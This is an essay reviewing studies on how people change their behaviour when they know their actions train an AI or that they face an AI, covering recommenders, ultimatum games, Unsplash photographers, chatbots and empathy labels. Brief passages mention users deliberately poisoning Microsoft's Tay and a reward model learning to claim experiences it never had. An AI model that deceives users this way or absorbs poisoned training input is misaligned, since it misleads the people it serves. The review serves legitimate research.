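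The company's error may do no harm at first, because the company will show her few cat videos, which is what she wanted from an app that she expected to overdo them. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour can benefit a platform if its algorithm stays the same and its interests are close enough to the user's. The error causes harm when the company uses the data for something else. For example, if it designs a new feed that never shows more than one cat video in ten, she would enjoy that one, but her old clicks suggest that she should get none. Cen and colleagues also show that a platform can be worse off after considering a wider range of possible user types, which would normally improve its predictions.

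Some Uber drivers cancel low-paying rides they would normally accept, because they have learned that the company's algorithm doesn't penalise them for it. Their cancellations, too, are a poor guide to which rides they would take under different rules.

In the 2023 model, users know exactly how the platform's algorithm works, which the model's creators call a strong assumption. Most people have only a rough idea. This makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because the company has to guess what they believe about the algorithm as well as what they like.

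### People who teach

An informed user may also want to help the system learn. Robotics research has studied this case in the most detail. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer what a person wants by finding a reward function that would make her actions sensible. They usually assume that she does the task as well as she can, and that she is either unaware of the robot learning from her or ignores it.

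Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that assuming people do tasks efficiently rules out most teaching. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate. In their model, the person and the robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to do a task less well if the robot learns more that way.

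In one example, a person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot makes the usual assumption that she is working only for herself.

| What she makes | Its value | What the robot then makes | Its value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
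| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

If she were alone, she would do best to make two paperclips. But the robot would learn from that choice only that she prefers paperclips, which could mean that staples are worthless to her. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. Taken literally, her choice suggests that she values the two items equally, which is slightly wrong, but it leads the robot to do what she wants.

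Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to communicate. This conclusion depends on the person and the system having the same goal. A user whose feed maximises the time she spends on it may have reason to teach it some of her tastes and hide others.

### The cost of guessing wrong

A developer often can't tell whether a person is teaching or just getting on with a task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she chooses actions that inform the learner. They asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

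Suppose a robot has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person uses either route half the time, while a pedagogic one always crosses the grass to make the point. The robot starts with a 50% estimate and sees someone take the pavement. If it treats her as literal, the chance that the grass is allowed falls to

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

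If the robot treats her as pedagogic, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If she is actually literal and just happened to take the pavement, the robot has become certain on weak evidence. If it instead treats a pedagogic person as literal, it ends up less certain than it could be.

Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff, treating a literal person as a teacher never gives a better result than treating a teacher as literal. The proof takes two steps:

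1. With a robot that expects literal behaviour, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because she has adapted her behaviour to that robot.
2. With a literal person, a robot that expects literal behaviour does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because its assumption is correct.

Milli and Dragan then tested the idea on records of 60 people crossing a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or cost two points. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. As predicted, wrongly assuming that people were teaching made inferences significantly less accurate than wrongly assuming that they were not. Assuming no teaching worked slightly better even for the people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not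 statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people varied in how much they taught, but estimating this for each person did not help.

This is a good argument for treating people as naive when they may be trying to help, but it doesn't extend to people who hide their tastes. If the aim is an accurate inference, the first step of the proof requires that the person's adaptation make the inference more accurate, and someone who hides her taste for cat videos by not clicking on them makes it less accurate. In that example, assuming she was naive led to the confident error.

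### An experiment with a music player

To look for strategic behaviour, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened to two five-minute sessions of recent hits. The songs were chosen at random, whatever the listener did, so only people's beliefs about the player could differ.

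The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was meant to find out what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also gave each participant one of three instructions. They told some that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest only to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify.

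People who were told that likes mattered liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The group without this information was roughly in the middle. Listening times should have varied more from song to song among people who thought the algorithm was timing them. There were signs of this, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

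Expecting recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs and to skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They listened to each song for roughly 18% less time on average. This fits the idea that they gave up some immediate enjoyment to show the algorithm what they liked.

If people used likes strategically, we would expect the information about likes to matter most to those who were going to get recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. People who were not going to get recommendations responded to the information about as much as those who were. One explanation is that they brought habits from real music services. Another is *experimenter demand*, in which participants do what they think the researchers want. Somebody who hears that an algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to press the like button.

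Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't be the main explanation. People told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, though their instructions didn't mention those buttons. Each participant knew only one version of the study's purpose, so they would have struggled to guess what the researchers hoped to find by comparing the two. Younger people responded to the promise of recommendations mainly with quick skips, while older people clicked on other controls more. A shared wish to please the researchers would not obviously produce that difference.

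The point about the unmentioned buttons is the most persuasive. The promise of recommendations may still have created some demand effect, because people testing an algorithm that "will try to learn" their tastes could think they are expected to give feedback. But even if they only wanted to help the algorithm, their behaviour would depend on what they believed about it, which would cause problems for a company that assumes it doesn't.

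Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them outside the study. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk. Others kept several YouTube accounts, browsed privately to avoid influencing their recommendations, or avoided liking a song because they liked nothing else by the artist.

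The 47% is a rough estimate. The question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which makes it easy to remember one, and behaving strategically occasionally is different from doing so with most clicks. Cen and colleagues also had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The answers still show that the same thumbs-up can mean "I like this song" or "I dislike this song, but please play others like it".

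Users who know that their behaviour trains a system also make a standard test harder to interpret. If a company tries a new recommender and the number of likes rises, these users may enjoy the new selection more, or they may enjoy it less and be pressing the like button more often to correct it.

### Training an AI to bargain

Treiman's experiments studied people who may have wanted to influence how an AI treats others as well as themselves. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject a small share because it seems unfair.

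In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. About half knew their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them. The others played the same game and heard nothing about training.

People who thought they were training an AI rejected significantly more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, than people who did not, but the two groups treated fair offers much the same. They may have done this for their own benefit, since a fairer AI would make them better offers in the next session, where the bonuses were larger. In a second experiment, with 335 people, the researchers therefore told one group that only other participants would encounter the AI. This group rejected about as many unfair offers as people who were training the AI for themselves. TRIADS, the university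 institute that funded the work, reports similar results when nobody in the study would encounter the AI.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little money. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. People tend to accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums might have changed the result.

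*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. The effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon, which suggests that it was not caused by a feeling of being on camera. When participants returned two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not.

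Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent. Either way, a company can't restore people's earlier behaviour just by telling them that the training has stopped. It also can't later treat someone who once knew about the training as an unaware user.

The reason for the change is less certain because the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Kool, one of the three researchers, suggests that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences, and the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

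A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), tested this by reversing the AI's role. Participants still responded to offers, but their responses now trained an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make in a later session. A calculating player would accept unfair offers, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept the player's own low offers later, but participants rejected them. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

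The result shows that participants were not strategically maximising their own earnings. But rejecting an offer could reflect either a quick reaction or a carefully considered view that an AI should stand up to unfair treatment, and the choices alone can't show which it was.

People may also want to teach a system things other than fairness. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users who knew that their behaviour was training it deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours.

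### People who agree without reading

In most of those experiments, it was obvious to participants that they were training an AI. Ordinary users are more likely to learn this from a consent form. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, separated three possible effects of such a form. People who agree to training may differ from those who refuse, knowing about the training may itself change behaviour, or the change may come only from reading how the data will be used.

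The study again used the ultimatum game. Its first experiment varied whether participants could opt in to AI training and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most did not read the details. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers.

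In a second experiment, some people received a brief explanation and others a detailed one. Both groups spent about the same time reading and changed their behaviour to a similar extent. More detail therefore seems to make little difference, at least in a short game.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about training changes the data only if they engage with the information. The evidence that engagement matters is limited, because participants in the first experiment chose whether to read the information. Someone who reads a notice about a low-stakes game may be unusually conscientious, and might have rejected more unfair offers even without reading it. Showing the details to a random half of participants and checking that they had read them would be a better test.

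The result for people who didn't read matters for deciding who counts as unaware. They had agreed to AI training, so in some sense they knew about it, but this had no visible effect on their behaviour. Whether a user has the training in mind when she acts seems to predict her behaviour better than whether she has received a notice.

### Photographers whose pictures became training data

Laboratory participants can reject an offer or skip a song but rarely have much reason to leave, whereas users of a real platform can stop contributing. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, using Unsplash, a website where about 360,000 people have shared some six million photographs and illustrations. In August 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 nature photographs that anyone could download in bulk and use to train commercial AI.

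Peukert and colleagues compared contributors whose work was in the set with those whose work was not. Contributors with pictures in the set left the platform at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month. Professional photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the set cut their uploads almost twice as much as people with one. The effect grew about two years later, when image generators became widely known.

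The set contained only nature photographs that Unsplash's editors had selected, so it was not a random sample, and the people who take such pictures may have had other reasons to upload less. But Peukert and colleagues also checked Instagram for some of the photographers and found no similar drop, so a general loss of interest in photography is an unlikely explanation. Professionals and people with several pictures in the set reacted more strongly, which also suggests that they were responding to a threat to their income.

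Nearly all of these photographers had already published their work under a licence that let others use it for free, even commercially. Their later behaviour suggests that many still minded this particular use, or began to mind it once it became easy to do on a large scale. An observer who saw only their choice of licence could have inferred that they did not mind what happened to their work.

Their departure also changed the pictures available for future training. New pictures from the affected group were about 30% less novel, measured by how much their descriptions differed from those of existing pictures. Individual photographers' work did not become less novel, so the drop came mainly from a change in who was still uploading. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the supply of new pictures, assuming everyone else would have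 reacted like the people in the first set.

Uploading a photograph is deliberate, unlike the clicks and viewing times that make up most implicit feedback, and photographs are easier to withhold. The study also doesn't separate photographers who knew their work was in the dataset from those who didn't. If some never found out, those who did probably reacted more strongly than the average.

### The missing unaware group

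To measure how knowledge of training changes behaviour, researchers need a comparison group without that knowledge, but none of the laboratory studies has a group that was completely unaware. In the music experiment, even people who expected no recommendations knew that the researchers would use their behaviour to learn about musical tastes. The experiment therefore compares people with different beliefs about how their behaviour would be used.

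The ultimatum experiments come closer to comparing informed users with unaware ones. People in the comparison group did not know that anyone's choices would train an AI, but they had consented to a psychology study and knew that researchers would see their answers. Some may have rejected unfair offers to appear principled, in which case the experiments could underestimate the difference between an informed user and one who has no idea that anyone is watching. The experiments could also overestimate it, because people in a study pay attention to instructions and may react to a fact about training that they would ignore on a busy website.

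Experimenter demand may explain some of the behaviour in the ultimatum game, because a participant who hears that her choices will train an AI could guess that the researchers want her to set a good example. The researchers had told returning participants that the training was over, so demand explains their behaviour less well, though they may still have wanted to look consistent. The Unsplash photographers are the best evidence against demand as a general explanation, because they were reacting to a real decision about their work and had no researcher to please.

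A company could run a more realistic experiment by showing a random selection of its users a prominent notice that their behaviour trains the system, then comparing their clicks with everyone else's. This would measure the notice's effect on ordinary behaviour, but it would also withhold from the comparison group information that the company had decided was worth giving to others.

### Consent and undistorted data

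The same conflict arises whenever a company collects behaviour for training. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw her data from AI training if she knew enough and had the choice. One interviewee described herself as "a reluctant participant in this". Interviewees believed that many other contributors, such as fellow moderators of online communities, had not thought about the matter and would object if they understood it. The interviewees knew more about AI than most contributors, so they may have been wrong about what the others would want. But if people don't know about the training, their silence doesn't show that they would agree to it.

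Making sure users know that their behaviour trains a system would change the data. Suppose, for illustration, that unaware people reject 50% of unfair offers and people who have read about the training reject 70%. If one user in ten reads a notice about it, the overall rejection rate is 52%, and the developer will hardly notice the difference. If everybody reads it, the rate is 70%. A notice that few people read therefore gives a company legal protection while barely changing its data, so a company that wants undistorted data has little reason to write a better one.

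A company could also switch to signals that users don't know about. If people are careful with the like button, for example, it could time how long they look at each post. Cen and colleagues warn that once users learn about the timing, they will adapt their scrolling too and trust the company less, and the company will have to look for another signal. They also doubt that waiting before using new data would help, because people think about how a platform uses their behaviour but not much about when.

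Their alternative is to remove the reason for strategic behaviour. They call an algorithm *trustworthy* if it gives users no incentive to behave strategically and guarantees them at least a certain average payoff. To work towards this, they suggest offering a choice of algorithms and giving users a direct way to say what they want. If the woman who likes the occasional cat video could limit them to one in ten of the videos she is shown, she could click on one without worrying that the app would then show her too many. Her click would again be good evidence that she wanted to watch the video, even though she knew that the app was learning from it.

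This solution has had little testing, and it addresses only people who change their behaviour to protect themselves. Participants in the ultimatum game had no need to protect themselves when other people were going to meet the AI, but they still changed their behaviour. Better controls over their own recommendations would not have removed their wish to make the AI fair.

It isn't clear that a developer should want to remove the effect of this awareness on users' behaviour. A person who accepts a $2 offer when she thinks nobody is learning from her shows what she will put up with. If she rejects the same offer when she is training an AI, she may be showing how she thinks people should treat each other. Her acceptance is more useful for predicting her next choice. Her rejection may be closer to what she would prefer on reflection, though a habit or a wish to look good could also produce it.

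Which behaviour is better for training also depends on what the system will do. Treiman gives the example of people who drive more carefully because they are teaching a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, she thinks a car trained to drive perfectly might be more dangerous than one that had learned what other drivers do. The car has to predict ordinary drivers, so it needs records of how they drive when they aren't setting an example. An AI that proposes how to divide money might do better if it learned from people who are setting one. In both cases, the developer would need to record what each person knew about the training, because the log of their choices doesn't show it.

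## Users who know that they are dealing with an AI

People can also change their behaviour because they know an AI is involved, whether or not the AI learns from them. To measure this, researchers keep a message or decision the same and change only whether people think it came from a human or an AI.

### Games with people and with ChatGPT

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of one player, who still received the money. A low offer to ChatGPT therefore left a person with less money.

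The researchers compared how people behaved in five cases:

- Their partner had chosen to let ChatGPT decide.
- A random draw had given the decision to ChatGPT.
- Their partner could have used ChatGPT but had chosen not to.
- A random draw had left the decision to their partner.
- They didn't know whether their partner or ChatGPT was deciding.

The table combines the two ChatGPT cases and the two human cases.

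| Behaviour | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned to a trusting partner, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular answer when trying to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered to the partner, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
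| Smallest offer they would accept, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the last is tiny. On an index of how much people's choices contributed to payoffs, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when the draw gave the decision to ChatGPT. People who didn't know who was deciding scored 0.71, about the same as those facing a human. Players behaved this way even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. When they could delegate secretly, players did hand over 41% of their decisions.

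Some of the differences reflect beliefs about ChatGPT more than attitudes towards it. In the Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 8 each and two who defect get 4 each. If only one cooperates, she gets 1 and the other gets 5. If the partner cooperates with probability x, a player can expect

8x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 7x from cooperating

5x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + x from defecting

Cooperating pays more whenever x is above one half. ChatGPT always cooperated, so people who defected lost money, probably because they had misjudged it. In the matching game, their doubts were justified, because ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular answer.

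People's beliefs about what ChatGPT would do can't explain why they returned less money, because they were deciding what to do if it had already trusted them. They also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided, even though a person received the money. The experiment may overstate these differences because the same people chose how to act with both a human and ChatGPT, which may have suggested that their answers should differ.

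### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

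| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% |
| Japan, second player in the trust game | 66% | 56% |
| United States, Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Japan, Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% |

As first players, 78% of the Americans trusted the AI, compared with 74% who trusted a human. But many took advantage of the AI once it had trusted them. Those who did rated their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.5 for Americans who had exploited a human. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI averaged 2.5, and felt about as guilty about exploiting a human.

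Karpus and colleagues describe this exploitation as absent in Japan, but their data are too weak to show that. The ten-point gap in the Japanese trust game was not statistically significant, but by their own calculation the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the trust game.

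Nobody received the points that the AI earned, so an American who took all 100 deprived nobody of money. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where a person did receive the money, people returned only about 8% less when ChatGPT decided. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison, but people may exploit an AI less when they know that a person will lose money.

### Repeated games and groups

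In some newer experiments, people cooperate as much with an AI as with another person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Against GPT-5.2, people cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication, 84% when they could chat before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. With chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though this difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

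No group played against a human without chat, so the experiment doesn't show that chatting removed a reluctance to cooperate with AI. The AI was also an unusually good partner, because it nearly always cooperated at first and rarely defected before the human did. People seemed to play differently against it. The most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's last move, while against the AI it was to cooperate regardless. People can therefore cooperate with humans and AI at similar rates but for different reasons.

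Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people in a group with a bot, which they labelled either a human or an AI. Each player decided how much of 100 tokens to contribute to a shared fund. The label had no detectable effect on contributions, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than five tokens. But players saw only the group's total, so they could not reward or punish the fourth member separately.

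Some of the unaware users, who were meant to think the bot was human, were suspicious. Across both versions, 19% of people said they had doubted that the group was as described, but leaving them out did not change the result.

### Sales calls from a chatbot

An older field experiment found a much larger effect on people who had not signed up for a laboratory game. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot revealed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

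Customers who knew that they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and they considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues conclude that customers' subjective perception of machines caused the drop in sales, since the chatbot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling, which doesn't mean it was useful to customers. Some who thought they were talking to a human may have stayed on the line because hanging up felt rude, and then bought something they didn't much want. The sales figures can't show whether disclosure put customers off a good product or made it easier to refuse a bad one.

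Disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced the loss of sales. Many customers may already have decided to buy by then, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they stopped minding. Disclosure also reduced sales less among people with experience of AI, so its effect may be smaller today.

### The same reply with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and received a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but they felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. The two effects seem to have been about equal in size. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the replies were labelled accurately.

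*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 people. People found AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human-written. Replies that emphasised shared feeling and care accounted for most of the effect. People also rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that an AI had helped with it. Hiding an AI's role therefore doesn't guarantee that users respond as they would to a human.

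A 2026 test with relationship advice found a weaker effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people 50 texts by humans and 50 by GPT-4, labelled at random. These are the average quality ratings from the first experiment, on a five-point scale:

| Actual author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
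| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The author affected ratings more than the label did, and the label's effect did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. However, average ratings for quality and all three kinds of empathy were lower with the AI label than with the human label, whoever had written the text. The researchers excluded 288 of 931 participants for misremembering their instructions, and the remaining groups were unequal in size. People may also care less about who advises an imaginary friend than about who responds to their own troubles.

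Labelling a text as AI-generated lowers some judgements of it but not others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people found advice less empathic and less reliable if they thought an AI had written or helped to write it, but just as easy to understand. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which such a label did not make arguments about public policy less persuasive, though most participants believed the label.

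An AI label can even make support more comforting. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, studied support after minor slights, such as a rude comment. People worried less about being judged when they thought the support came from an AI, and felt better afterwards. All participants were employed Americans. The researchers measured their feelings immediately and studied only minor slights, so the benefit may not last or apply to more serious problems.

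### Applicants who expect an AI to assess them

An AI label can also change what people reveal about themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in 12 studies that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them (*AI assessment changes human behavior*).

In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If a firm accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but failed with a human one. If the 5.42 average is accurate, people exaggerated for both assessors, but more for the AI.

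Applicants seem to do this because they think an AI values analytical ability. When participants had to consider why this belief might be wrong, their self-descriptions became about as analytical as those of people with a human assessor. Other participants, who had to explain how an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition, presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human assessor.

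Applicants may also make this adjustment when they haven't been told that an AI is assessing them. The researchers surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not said who assessed them, but on average they thought it was mostly an algorithm. Applicants with stronger suspicions reported changing their behaviour slightly more. A company that doesn't disclose its AI therefore can't assume that applicants are behaving as they would for a human assessor.

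### What this means for training data

Data from people who think they are dealing with a human may therefore be a poor guide to what they want when they know they are dealing with an AI. Even their writing style differs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than those to AI assistants, and 5.3% higher for grammar. A developer who learned from conversations with human agents to treat thanks as a sign of satisfaction would underrate a chatbot that served its customers equally well.

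A label that lowered every rating by the same amount would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons, because only the difference between two scores matters. Problems arise when the label affects some replies more than others, as Rubin and colleagues found. Suppose reply A says "I've been through this too, and it hurts", and reply B accurately describes the user's feelings and asks what happened next. The scores below are invented.

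| Supposed author | Score for A | Score for B | Chance that the user prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.0 | 5.5 | 62% |
| AI | 5.0 | 5.2 | 45% |

A chatbot trained on the first row would learn to claim experiences it has never had, even though users who know it is a chatbot would slightly prefer the other reply. Conversely, if a company trained a tool for drafting human counsellors' messages on ratings from users who knew they were talking to a chatbot, the tool might leave out the personal remarks that people value from a counsellor.

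It isn't clear how often such reversals happen. Festor and colleagues found no significant evidence that the label affected GPT-4's texts differently from human-written ones, but they did not compare replies that share feelings with replies that don't. Developers could find out by having people compare the same pairs of replies under both labels.

When people don't know who they are dealing with, the results from Dvorak and colleagues suggest treating their data like data from people facing a human. This is only a starting point, because the job applicants and some of Rubin and colleagues' participants had their own suspicions about who they were dealing with.

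### Prejudice or part of the preference

On one interpretation, these labels expose a prejudice. If the words are the same, the reader gets the same thing, so a developer should train on ratings from people who don't know the source. On another view, the source is part of what people care about. A letter of condolence means more from a friend than from a stranger, even if the wording is identical, because the friend's letter shows she cares.

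A general prejudice against AI doesn't fit the evidence well. Such a prejudice should have made medical advice seem harder to understand and political arguments less convincing, and it would not have helped people who feared being judged. Anwar and Georgalos also cite Qin and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people favour an AI when they consider it more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Such people seem to judge whether an AI suits the task.

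Some label effects rest on mistakes, and a developer can reasonably discount those. People who defected against ChatGPT in the Stag Hunt wanted the higher payoff and misjudged how to get it. The job applicants guessed what an AI would reward, and changed their answers when they questioned that guess.

The desire for human sympathy is harder to dismiss. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose between accurately labelled replies from a human and an AI. Across four studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. In the fourth study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and chose the human 58% of the time.

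On the first interpretation, these people were depriving themselves of better replies. But the ratings covered comfort, care and validation, and people may also have wanted somebody to know what had happened to them. The comparison also isn't entirely fair. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI for situations where its replies would suit them. In the first two studies, research assistants wrote the human replies about imaginary situations. The AI's advantage was much smaller in the third study, which used carefully selected human replies.

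Some people seem to want human sympathy as a matter of principle. Nautilus reports that in one of Rubin and colleagues' experiments, 40% of people said they would wait up to two years for a human response. Hardly anyone would still need comfort about the same event by then, so this is weak evidence of what they would do. It does suggest they wanted more than well-chosen words.

If this preference is genuine, hiding the AI label doesn't satisfy it. A user who feels heard because she believes a person read her message is mistaken about what she values. Her high rating shows how much she would value those words from a person, but not that she would want them from an AI.

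The money that people returned in Dvorak and colleagues' trust game is harder to interpret. Participants returned less when ChatGPT had made the decision, although a person received the money either way. They may have felt that someone who had not personally trusted them deserved less in return, which is a defensible view, or they may have lost sight of the person behind the AI. Reminding them who would receive the money, and then letting them revise their decision, would help to separate the two explanations.
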